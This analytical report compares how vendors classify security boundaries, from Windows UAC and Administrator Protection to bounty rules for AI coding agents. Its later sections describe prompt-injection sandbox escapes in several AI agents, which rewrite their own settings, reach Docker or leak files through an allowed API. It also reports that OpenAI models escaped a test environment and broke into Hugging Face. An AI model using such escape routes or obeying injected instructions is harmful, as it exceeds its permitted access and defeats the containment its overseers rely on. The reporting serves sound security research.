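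In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these systems, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server, and the equipment for the cheapest cost about $50. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside their threat models. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, and AMD did not plan any mitigations.

Many vendors exclude physical attacks, as the Linux kernel's developers do by default. This exclusion is harder to defend for confidential computing, because the people with physical access to a cloud server usually work for the cloud company or its data centre, and customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust them. When Microsoft introduced confidential computing on Azure in 2017, it told customers that the service would protect their data from malicious insiders with direct access to the hardware,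 so customers could reasonably have expected an attack using a $50 device to be in scope.

Microsoft's statement may have been reasonable at the time. Early versions of SGX checked whether anyone had altered memory or replaced it with an older copy, but they could protect only around a hundred megabytes. For later server processors, Intel dropped those checks so that SGX could protect hundreds of gigabytes. This made SGX much more useful but weakened its protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Because the name stayed the same, customers had to follow changes in the processor's threat model to notice.

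### Node.js and the sandboxes built on it

Node.js uses V8 to run JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. Its vm module runs code with a separate set of global variables, which makes it look like a sandbox. The Node.js developers write in their documentation that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tell users not to run untrusted code with it. The code runs in the same process as the rest of the program, and separating the variables does not remove any of that process's permissions.

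Many programmers wanted a sandbox anyway, because a separate process or virtual machine is slower and harder to work with. Patrik Šimek's library vm2 offered one by using the vm module and adding checks on every object that passed between the untrusted code and the rest of the program. Programmers downloaded it millions of times a month. Researchers kept finding ways out, and these escapes received CVEs as failures of the isolation promised by vm2, even though the Node.js developers had never promised to prevent them.

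Šimek ended the project in July 2023 after concluding that its problems could not be properly fixed, and recommended a library called isolated-vm instead. Šimek later resumed work on vm2, fixed another critical escape in January 2026 and warned that more would probably follow. A user who reads this unusually frank warning can decide whether to accept the risk, but users of a larger product that contains vm2 may never see it or the one in the Node.js documentation.

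### What moves a mechanism between classes

The work needed to keep a security promise explains much of this. The runc maintainers had known for years that one of the 2025 attacks was possible in principle and had discussed it at conferences, but they were still working on a thorough defence when the flaw was disclosed. If a known weakness takes that long to remove, declaring containers a boundary means accepting a long backlog of urgent repairs. Preserving compatibility adds to the work. Some of the first runc patches broke unusual but working container set-ups, and the maintainers had to adjust the patches.

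A new protection can also change how a vendor classifies old flaws. Chrome's MiraclePtr makes it much harder to exploit a common kind of memory error, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Since Chrome 128, Google has treated errors that MiraclePtr covers as stability problems instead of security issues. Google pays for ways to bypass MiraclePtr, and SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 the reward was as high as the maximum for a complete attack on Chrome. Microsoft normally makes no promise about such mitigations, but Google relies on MiraclePtr so heavily that one bypass could turn many supposedly harmless bugs back into vulnerabilities.

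Graphics code shows the same effect across browsers and devices. Under the Chrome rules, taking over the graphics process counts as a sandbox escape on Android, where that process has no sandbox, but falls into a lower category elsewhere. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced a plan to put Firefox's graphics code in its own sandboxed process on every operating system during 2026. Mozilla immediately stopped treating flaws in that code as full sandbox escapes, before the new sandbox had reached all users.

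It is harder to show that a competitor's promise influences a vendor. Firefox adopted its own form of site isolation in 2021, three years after Chrome, and by then users and security researchers could compare the two browsers. But Spectre also threatened Firefox, so Mozilla had good reason to make the change regardless of what Google did.

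## What a declaration does to bug reports, patches and bounties

Windows has two mechanisms for stopping a program from silently gaining administrator rights. Microsoft calls the older one, User Account Control (UAC), a best-effort protection, but it introduced the newer one, Administrator Protection, as a security boundary. Forshaw has looked for flaws in both, and his account shows how a bug finder and a vendor behave when the vendor has promised to fix flaws and when it hasn't.

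### User Account Control

Suppose Ana's account on the shared computer has administrator rights. Under UAC, Windows gives her two sets of privileges. Her programs normally run with the limited set, and she has to approve when one of them needs more. But both sets belong to the same account, so a limited program can change files and settings that her administrator programs later use. Microsoft has since called this shared profile a "major design compromise". To reduce the number of prompts, it compromised further in Windows 7 by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights without approval. Attackers then wrote malware that exploited those programs.

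By 2007 Microsoft was telling customers that UAC was not a security boundary. Forshaw, writing for Google Project Zero in January 2026, describes this as a downgrade that made fixing bypasses a low priority. The public tool UACMe lists 81 bypass techniques, and malware regularly uses known bypasses. Microsoft has closed some of them in major Windows updates, but others still worked on the latest version of Windows 11 when Forshaw wrote. In the October 2026 copy of its servicing criteria, Microsoft offers neither servicing nor a bounty for UAC.

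Some people reported bypasses anyway, and Microsoft fixed some of them. In 2017 Forshaw reported a way around one of UAC's checks on where a program is stored, and Microsoft fixed it in a later version of Windows without issuing a security bulletin. Forshaw says Microsoft never officially acknowledges such fixes, so customers can't learn from Microsoft which bypasses still work on their computers. UACMe is a better record, but attackers can read it too.

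### Administrator Protection

Holdsworth (2024) announced the replacement on Microsoft's behalf in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, describing it as "a new security boundary with our support to fix any reported security bugs". The replacement gives Ana a hidden second account that Windows uses only for administrator tasks. Windows grants administrator rights to one program at a time and withdraws them when the program ends. Ana's ordinary programs should not be able to change the hidden account's files, and no program should get administrator rights without her approval.

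The new design drew partly on the work of researchers to whom Microsoft had promised nothing. *Administrator Protection Review* (Chester, 2025), an outside test of a preview version, described it as built on "out of scope" UAC bypasses and researchers' hard work. The review also found that some known bypasses still worked.

Forshaw normally leaves unreleased features alone because their code may be temporary and Microsoft issues no bulletin for a flaw that it fixes before release. This time Microsoft approached him, shared a design document and assured him that it would fix whatever he found. The document didn't make clear what would count as breaking the boundary, so Forshaw assumed that a program would have to gain administrator rights without a prompt, or interfere with the hidden account or its running programs. Under that definition, a program that gets administrator rights because Ana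 approved a misleading prompt hasn't broken the boundary.

Forshaw had agreed only to comment on the document, but he also examined the software and found nine bypasses. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before release and others through security bulletins. At least one fix was incomplete at first. According to Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it properly*, Forshaw reported the flaw on 8 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 12 November, shortly after Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline. Forshaw then reopened the report, and the flaw became public.

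Five of the nine bypasses had a common cause, which Forshaw explained in a second post for Google Project Zero. Windows gives screen readers and other accessibility programs extra privileges without a prompt so that they can work with administrator windows. But it ran these programs under the limited user's account, a weakness already known from UAC. Microsoft fixed individual flaws and changed the design so that accessibility programs now run under a restricted form of the hidden account.

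### The weakness Forshaw did not report

Another of the bypasses used a weakness in how Windows sets up drive letters for a new logon session. Forshaw had known about it for many years. He says he didn't report it earlier because he had never found a practical way to exploit it under UAC, and since UAC was not a boundary, "there was no point reporting it".

UAC's status therefore only partly explains why Forshaw didn't report the weakness earlier. Even if UAC had been a boundary, Microsoft might well have rejected a report without a working attack. But Administrator Protection creates a new logon session for each administrator task, which made the old weakness exploitable. The resulting bypass depended on five Windows behaviours, and Forshaw doesn't necessarily blame Microsoft for missing it in testing. He thinks he probably found it only because he already knew about the odd behaviour.

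Microsoft also missed bypasses that were already public. Forshaw had described one in a blog post, and it still worked in the preview. He thinks it "slipped through the cracks" because it was only a UAC bypass. So without a promise of repair, finders may keep flaws to themselves, and the vendor may lose track of published ones. Encouraging more reports would help only with the unreported flaws.

### How much the label explains

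The counts of 81 bypasses for UAC and nine for Administrator Protection are not comparable. Researchers and criminals had almost twenty years to attack UAC, which runs on a huge number of computers, whereas one expert found the nine while studying a preview.

The flaws that affected both mechanisms are better evidence. Microsoft had left several of them open in UAC and fixed them once they also broke Administrator Protection. But the design had changed along with the label. Fixing one flaw in UAC achieved little while dozens of others stayed open and the shared account kept producing more. Administrator Protection used a separate account and had no silent approvals, so each fix was worth more. Microsoft's invitation to Forshaw was another difference. The label may have changed what Microsoft did, but Microsoft could credibly use it only because the new design was easier to defend.

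The Windows container dispute of 2021 is a cleaner comparison because Microsoft changed its policy without first redesigning the containers. Microsoft then fixed the two escapes that Forshaw had seen little point in reporting. Its opposite decisions on SafeBreach's two findings in 2024 also suggest that policy affects which flaws get fixed, though those flaws differed in other ways too.

These cases are fairly strong evidence that classification affects which flaws Microsoft repairs. The evidence that it affects what people report is weaker, because it comes mostly from one researcher explaining his own choices. A better test would take many mechanisms that vendors reclassified without redesigning, and compare the number of reports and the time to a patch before and after the reclassification.

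### Off by default and missing from the list

Microsoft switched Administrator Protection off on 1 December 2025 because of a compatibility problem with other software. Forshaw thought the problem was unlikely to be related to the bypasses in his post. On 9 June 2026, while the feature was still off, Microsoft published a CVE for another bypass. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the bypass's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists the affected versions of Windows. Customers can use that list to check whether a computer has the fix, which is hard to do for a UAC bypass.

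The feature returned in August 2026, according to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), but it is off by default. It was still off by default in September, when Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) described the year's main Windows release. In November, Giret (2026) reported in *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs* that this release was reaching every computer that could run it. Holdsworth had said in 2024 that Microsoft aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon", but two years later a customer who changes no settings still has UAC.

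It has also become less clear whether Microsoft regards the feature as a boundary. Holdsworth wrote that the separate account protected administrator tasks from malware, "thus making elevation a security boundary". Microsoft's documentation still contained nearly the same words in April 2026, but its August 2026 page omits them. In its release notes, Microsoft writes only that the feature helps to "harden Windows", which could equally describe a best-effort protection.

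Microsoft's servicing criteria don't settle whether Administrator Protection is a security boundary. The May 2026 revision doesn't list it as a boundary, a serviced feature or a best-effort protection, and by default Microsoft does not treat an unnamed component as a boundary. But Microsoft issued a CVE and a fix for the June bypass, as it does for flaws in things it has promised to defend. That response fits the promise in its 2024 announcement, although a researcher who reads only the current criteria would have good reason to doubt that the promise still stands.

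### What a report is worth to its finder

A finder who is deciding whether to report a flaw can compare the expected payment with the alternatives. Reporting makes financial sense if

p × R − c > A

where p is the chance that the vendor accepts the report for payment, R is the reward, c is the cost of preparing the report, and A is the value of the best alternative.

The table uses the maximum awards that Microsoft listed for the Windows Insider Preview bounty programme in June 2026. That programme doesn't list an award for virtual-machine escapes, so the first row uses the top of the range that Bekker (2017) reported for Hyper-V flaws. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a working demonstration costs the finder $1,500 in time and that the alternative is worth nothing.

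| What the finder demonstrates | Maximum award | Chance of acceptance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifying flaw in Hyper-V (2017 award) | $250,000 | 0.6% |
| An escape from the Edge browser's sandbox | $30,000 | 5% |
| A gain of administrator or full system rights, for example through the kernel | $8,000 | 19% |
| A gain of an ordinary user's rights | $2,000 | 75% |
| A bypass of a security feature | $1,000 | Cannot break even |
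| A bypass of UAC | Nothing | Cannot break even |

Payments can be much lower than these maximums. In 2017, payments for Hyper-V flaws started at $5,000. At that amount, the finder would need a 30% chance of acceptance.

A declaration makes payment possible in most of these rows but doesn't determine the amount. The AppContainer sandbox is one of Microsoft's ten boundaries, yet an escape from it doesn't qualify for the $30,000 award. Microsoft reserves that award for escapes from four sandboxed programs, including the Edge process that displays web pages. A kernel flaw worth up to $8,000 by itself can earn up to $30,000 if the finder shows that it works from inside one of these programs. Microsoft pays more for the attacks it most wants to hear about, which are only some of the attacks it has promised to fix.

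A flaw's category can matter as much as the declaration. The security company Mondoo titled its page on the June 2026 flaw *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, placing it among bypasses of security features. If Microsoft used that category for a bounty, the finder could receive at most $1,000. If it counted the same attack as a gain of administrator rights, the maximum would be $8,000, though the danger to Ana would be the same. With a 50% chance of acceptance and $1,500 in costs, the finder could expect to lose $1,000 under the first category or make up to $2,500 under the second.

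A flaw in Administrator Protection may have less than a 50% chance of earning a bounty. To be eligible, a flaw must affect a feature that the servicing criteria mark as both serviced and open to bounties, and the criteria don't mention Administrator Protection.

Someone who finds a flaw can often benefit from it without reporting it. Chester's team, which tests clients' defences, studied Administrator Protection to find out whether the team's tools would still work. For that kind of work, a bypass that Microsoft doesn't plan to fix is more useful than one that will soon disappear. A finder can also publish a flaw to build a reputation, or sell it to somebody who wants to use it. Without a bounty, reporting the flaw can make these options worthless and give the finder nothing in return.

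Forshaw works for Google, so a few thousand dollars from Microsoft probably matters less to him than whether his work leads to a fix. He prefers to study released features because he can be confident that Microsoft will treat his findings as real security issues and fix them promptly. For researchers like him, the promise of a fix is a large part of the reward, and it also affects where they choose to look for flaws.

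### Payment without repair, and repair without payment

A vendor can pay for a report without promising to fix the flaw. Microsoft states in its servicing criteria that bounty programmes cover many of its best-effort features, although it marks nine of the sixteen, including UAC, as ineligible. According to Bekker, Microsoft offered up to $200,000 in 2017 through two bounties, one for bypasses of its exploit mitigations and one for defensive ideas.

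Vendors have a good reason to pay for such bypasses, because a single one can make many different flaws easier to exploit. But fixing one may require a redesign too large for a monthly update, and a vendor that isn't sure it can deliver that redesign may prefer not to promise a fix. Google similarly offered rewards for breaking the V8 sandbox before it was ready to call the sandbox a security boundary.

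Microsoft also fixes some flaws without paying the people who report them. Its Insider Preview bounty programme excludes flaws in components for which Microsoft is already working on large-scale fixes, and types of flaw for which it is investigating a broad mitigation. This avoids paying many people for variations on a known problem, but someone who spent weeks finding such a flaw may receive only a public acknowledgement.

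A repair doesn't always leave a public record. Microsoft fixed the drive-letter weakness in time for Administrator Protection's first public release, so the flaw has no security bulletin. Counting only bulletins would underestimate both what Forshaw found and what Microsoft fixed.

### Whether promises discourage declarations

If each declared boundary commits a vendor to urgent repairs, the vendor can save work by declaring fewer boundaries. UAC is consistent with this incentive, since Microsoft responded to a weak mechanism by declining to treat it as a boundary.

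The Windows criteria as a whole don't show a retreat. Since the 2018 draft, Microsoft has added two boundaries and three explicit non-boundaries. In May 2026 it also added a category for protecting keys and credentials to the features it intends to service. Among other things, it now intends to fix flaws that let an attacker with administrator rights steal certain protected keys. This count omits any new form of isolation that Microsoft has shipped without naming it in the criteria.

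Administrator Protection may turn out to be an example. Microsoft called it a boundary in 2024, learned of at least ten bypasses and later removed the word "boundary" from its documentation. Microsoft may be backing away from a promise that proved hard to keep, or the change may have been only editorial. The June 2026 CVE suggests that Microsoft has not abandoned the promise.

Declaring fewer boundaries can be better for customers than declaring one falsely. If Microsoft had called UAC a boundary and left its bypasses open, people would have relied on it for protection it couldn't provide. A missing declaration is more worrying if the vendor could build a defensible mechanism but has little reason to while the weak one carries no obligations.

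UAC was arguably such a case. It already had a safer mode, in which somebody with a separate administrator account types a password at the prompt. That mode kept the two accounts apart and never approved a program silently, but it was impractical for a person using a computer alone. Microsoft didn't announce a version that would work for somebody like Ana until 2024. Forshaw thinks Microsoft still wasn't "as bold as they could have been", because the new version adapted UAC's existing code and inherited almost twenty years of unfixed bypasses. Microsoft could postpone fixing those bypasses while it promised nothing, but several became urgent when it tried to turn the mechanism into a boundary.

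## How AI vendors classify escapes from their agents' sandboxes

When somebody gets past a protection, a company that sells AI agents can treat the bypass as a flaw to repair or as a known limit of the design, the same choice Microsoft faced with UAC. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made that choice mostly in bounty rules and replies to individual researchers, rather than in a list of boundaries like the one for Windows. Their decisions depend partly on each sandbox's components and who controls them.

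### Three designs from one company

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products, which differ in how much they ask of the user.

The claude.ai website runs Claude's code in containers on Anthropic's servers without asking the user for approval. Like a hosting company with hostile tenants, Anthropic has to protect its own servers and isolate its customers from one another. gVisor provides much of that protection. Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor.

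Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs that they had stopped paying attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox based on Seatbelt or bubblewrap, which lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

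The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox, but a part of Claude Code that runs outside the sandbox decides whether each command uses it. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's click or a persuasive hidden instruction can lead that part to run a command without the sandbox. Containment therefore depends on Apple's or Linux's code, on Anthropic's code and on the user.

Claude Cowork relies less on its users' judgment, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge command-line instructions. Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor confines Cowork's virtual machine to the folder that the user shares, and passwords and keys stay outside. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent took complete control of the system inside it, but the other four depend on that system.

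In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. It also moved out the local connectors, which link the agent to other software on the computer and now run like any other software that the user installs.

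The designs also differ in what can leak when the user is deceived. In Anthropic's staged test, Claude Code could leak credentials because it could read them on the employee's computer. Cowork could have read such credentials only if the user had put them in the shared folder.

### A leak through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the outside addresses on an approved list, which has to include Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to send the user's other files through that API to a stranger's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because the API's address was on the list. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", although the files had left the virtual machine.

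This was a security failure if Anthropic had promised that the user's files would stay with the user, but not if it had promised only that the virtual machine would contact no unapproved addresses. A vendor can keep the second kind of promise even when the customer loses data. Microsoft states most of its Windows security goals as the first kind, naming what an attacker must not be able to read or change.

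Anthropic fixed the flaw anyway. It now treats each entry on the list as permission to use everything that the address offers, and it added a second filter that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own credential. That filter runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from others, so an agent in full control of the virtual machine could probably remove it.

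Anthropic concludes that its own components are weaker than the hypervisors and gVisor. This is a reason to build on mechanisms that other companies already defend, although the lab will usually have to supply the parts specific to AI agents, such as the list of approved addresses.

### One report, three answers

The same question came up repeatedly in 2026, when researchers tested coding agents from several vendors. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven findings by the security company Pillar in Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or load.

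Pillar sells software that monitors agents for this kind of event, so it has an interest in making the findings look serious. Public vulnerability records confirm several of Cursor's fixes. The evidence for OpenAI's and Google's decisions comes mainly from the researchers who received them.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) describes sending nearly the same sandbox-escape report to three vendors. All three products stopped the agent from writing outside the project folder. But once the user had allowed network access, the agent could send commands to Docker's background service, which could reach the user's whole home directory.

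Cursor's maker rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, confirms the fix and gives the flaw a score of 7.7 out of 10. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed the report as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It reasoned that this was not an escape from the default sandbox because a user has to explicitly allow access to Docker. The Gemini CLI team said the behaviour was not a bug because the documentation already described the risk.

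Cursor's users also had to change a default setting, by turning on network access, so that requirement doesn't explain why the vendors gave different answers. Cursor's maker seems to have judged the sandbox by what users would expect of it after changing the setting, whereas OpenAI judged it by the settings it ships. OpenAI's position is defensible if the product tells users what they give up when they allow the connection. Google's is weaker, because a warning in the documentation helps only careful readers avoid the danger, and everyone else has a sandbox that doesn't do what its name suggests.

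Cursor's maker has been unusually explicit about its threat model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), the public record of an escape fixed in February, describes the attacker as "a malicious agent (ie prompt injection)". Prompt injection means hostile instructions hidden in content that a model reads. If the agent is the attacker, then writing a file to trigger a command outside the sandbox clearly counts as an escape.

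The company was slower to tell the public. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), version 3.0 came out on 2 April and repaired two flaws that scored 9.8, the Docker flaw, and one that let the editor run commands from a settings file without the user's approval. The record of the settings flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), appeared on 15 June with a score of 8.5, and the Docker record followed on 11 August. Customers who hadn't updated in April went months without a public record of why they should.

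### Settings that the agent could rewrite

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, which sells attack simulations, made a similar comparison in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. They described agents that could change their own tool's settings from inside the sandbox. The next time the tool started, it applied the new settings outside the sandbox.

According to Cymulate, Anthropic received the report about Claude Code on 5 January 2026 and deployed a fix 16 days later. In February, Anthropic paid a bounty and the flaw received a CVE with a score of 7.7. Google acknowledged the Gemini CLI report on 7 January but had neither accepted nor rejected it by 7 April, when Cymulate published its findings. OpenAI closed the Codex report as informational after eight days, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings needed the user's approval.

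Cymulate replied that prompt injection was only the way in, and that the flaw was in the sandbox, which let the agent create a settings folder without approval if none existed. OpenAI didn't answer. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bounty reports, confirmed the closure in March.

Cymulate has the better argument on the first point. A sandbox is meant to contain a model that has already been misled, so a vendor that rejects every report beginning with a misled model leaves the sandbox little to defend against. V8's developers took the opposite approach with their sandbox by giving testers full control of everything inside it. OpenAI's second reason is a factual claim about Codex, which Cymulate says its video demonstration contradicts.

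OpenAI confused whether to pay for a flaw with whether to fix it when it handled another Codex report. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI reproduced the flaw and then rejected it on 13 April as outside the scope of its bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it wasn't asking for money and wanted to know when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default version of Codex. The Zero Day Initiative published its warning on 28 April, with no fix to recommend and no advice except to restrict use of the product. Microsoft's criteria avoid this confusion by listing separately whether Microsoft intends to fix a flaw and whether it will pay a bounty for it.

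OpenAI treats some escapes as vulnerabilities. Cohen and colleagues reported that it fixed a flaw in the list of commands that Codex runs without asking, and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug. OpenAI had chosen that list itself, so the decision fits a policy of defending little beyond the product's default settings.

### Google's known issues

When Google released Antigravity in November 2025, it published a page of known issues that didn't qualify for rewards. Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted Google's admission that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". In the terms used for Windows, Google was saying that file access had only best-effort protection.

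Some of these issues predated Antigravity, which Google had based on code licensed from Windsurf. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger found that flaws reported to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present in Antigravity, and guessed that the release had caught Google's security team off guard.

A list of known issues is useful to customers, but a vendor can apply it to new reports that don't quite match. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (deadbits, 2025) describes a newly reported flaw that Google called expected behaviour and linked to a known issue. deadbits objected that the known issue was somewhat different. Under a similar rule for Claude Code, Anthropic will probably close new reports of ways around the permission requests as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

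Google gives stronger support to restrictions that users switch on. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes the known-issues page, where Google invites reports if the agent runs code while automatic execution is off. Google also fixed a bypass of Antigravity's Strict Mode, according to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team.

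Google accepted Pillar's two Antigravity findings, one of which bypassed the product's Secure Mode, as valid security vulnerabilities. It praised the reports but lowered the vulnerabilities' rating because it considered them difficult to exploit. To exploit one of them, Google said, an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar's summary lists no fix for either.

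That obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because programmers routinely open other people's code. Anthropic observes that developers install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. A condition that would make an attack on Ana's word processor unlikely may often be met when the target is a coding agent.

### A fix that customers could not look up

Anthropic has handled flaws in Claude Code less consistently than Cymulate's praise suggests. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the researcher Aonan Guan described two failures of Claude Code's network restrictions. In the first, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025. The flaw received a CVE, but the record named a software library inside Claude Code rather than Claude Code itself, and Guan said most users didn't know the library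 existed. Another researcher, in *allowedDomains*, noted that the flaw's severity score was only 1.8 out of 10 in the record and that the release notes didn't mention security.

The second failure lasted from October 2025 until the spring of 2026 and has no CVE. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own staff had found the flaw and that it had published the fix on 27 March, a week before Guan reported it. This explains why Guan's report counted as a duplicate but not why there is no CVE, since customers with an old version were equally exposed whoever found the flaw first. Microsoft's quiet fixes to UAC left its customers with the same problem, but Microsoft had told them that UAC was not a boundary.

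### What the programmes cover

In their published rules, the vendors distinguish between sandbox escapes, prompt injections and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

OpenAI runs two public programmes, including a security bounty that pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quoted the November 2024 rules, which excluded code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox because running code there is the purpose of the feature. To qualify, a researcher had to prove that the code had escaped the sandbox.

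OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty on 25 March for harms that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers hidden text that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. A month earlier, OpenAI had rejected Cymulate's report, partly because prompt injection was out of scope. The threshold for the bounty makes reports easier to check, but it excludes attacks that succeed one time in twenty, which can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying.

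Anthropic's current bounty rules, dated 7 May 2026, cover only its infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes. They also exclude social engineering, so an outsider who deceived a customer the way Anthropic's tester deceived an employee would probably earn nothing. A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation can earn $100. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers the company's internet-facing systems and has similar exclusions. It commits Anthropic to acknowledging a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a repair.

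Google introduced its AI reward programme in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported rewards of up to $30,000, including bonuses, and described the most serious category as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". The programme excludes jailbreaks, as Arghire reported for SecurityWeek.

In August 2023, Microsoft published severity ratings for AI flaws as an extension of its bug bar, to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss them (Microsoft, 2023). In the November 2024 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without any action by the user. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats this as a content issue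 and assesses it separately. Extracting a model's hidden instructions is out of scope.

| Vendor | Sandbox escape | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Harm after the user clicks "trust" or loosens a setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eligible if code gets outside (2024 rules), but OpenAI rejected one outside the default version of Codex | Safety bounty, if it causes harm and works at least half the time | Excluded, apart from special campaigns | Informational in the Docker case |
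| Anthropic | Paid and fixed in Claude Code | Not named as a category | Excluded, apart from separate bounties | The user's responsibility if other software runs files edited in auto-accept mode |
| Google | Valid in Antigravity, with a lower rating if hard to exploit | Eligible if it changes a victim's account or data; known Antigravity issues excluded | Excluded | Lower rating in Antigravity; "documented" in Gemini CLI |
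| Microsoft | No separate category for AI | Critical without a click, Important with one | Content issue if only the output changes | No separate rule, but a click lowers the rating |

The vendors have a reasonable case for keeping jailbreaks out of these programmes. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explained that a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while a risk of abuse is often part of a useful feature and needs protection against large-scale exploitation. OpenAI similarly says it may reward a report outside its listed categories if the report identifies a direct path to harm and specific steps to remedy it. A report of a single jailbreak rarely includes such steps, because blocking one prompt leaves many variations unblocked.

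Anthropic and OpenAI look for jailbreaks through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for prompts that reliably defeated its safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its biological safety questions.

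The argument is much weaker for a prompt injection that escapes a sandbox. The vendor may not be able to stop hidden text from influencing the model, but it can stop the agent from rewriting its own settings or sending commands to Docker. The fixes in Cursor and Claude Code show that this is possible.

### After the user clicks "trust"

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder when they open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a folder's contents run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer.

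Users take on more of the responsibility once they have agreed. In its documentation, Anthropic makes them responsible for checking the code and commands that Claude proposes. Under its bounty rules, a user who turns on the mode in which Claude edits files without asking is also responsible if other software on the computer then runs an edited file. Anthropic does not consider that a vulnerability in Claude Code.

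Vendors have to limit their responsibility somewhere, because some users do want an agent to run whatever is in a folder, and the program cannot detect which users have misunderstood the question. Microsoft makes a similar argument about administrators. But under its AI ratings, Microsoft keeps some responsibility even when a user has clicked. A click lowers a prompt injection from Critical to Important, and under the Windows criteria a flaw with either rating is normally serious enough to fix.

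Anthropic's own figures also give reason to doubt that approving a request should shift responsibility to the user. Users approved 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic concluded that people paid less attention as they saw more requests, and built the sandbox partly for that reason.

When an agent edits a file and another program runs it, Cursor's maker and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, can disagree about whether that is a vulnerability. Cursor's maker fixed a flaw in which the editor's own Python extension ran a file that the agent had changed. Anthropic's exclusion applies to other companies' software, and to a mode that it offers as a convenience rather than a sandbox. Someone who loses data this way would need to know which program ran the file, and which mode the agent used to edit it, to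 tell whether the vendor would call it a vulnerability.

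## Containment claims inside AI labs and the 2026 test escapes

Outside researchers can install Cursor or Claude Code and look for a way out of its sandbox, but they can't do the same with the environments where an AI lab trains and tests its models. The lab builds and runs these environments, decides what to claim about them, and is often the only party able to notice when one fails.

A lab relies on such an environment most heavily when it tests how well a model can break into computers. To measure the model's full ability, the lab turns off the classifiers and reduces the refusals in its released products. The lab then tells the model to break into systems, and little except the environment limits what it can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left such an environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

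### What OpenAI claimed

In a post on 21 July announcing its role, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it ran such tests in "a highly isolated environment", where models could use the network only to install software packages. It announced in the same post that the isolation had failed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI added that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it did not describe those tests.

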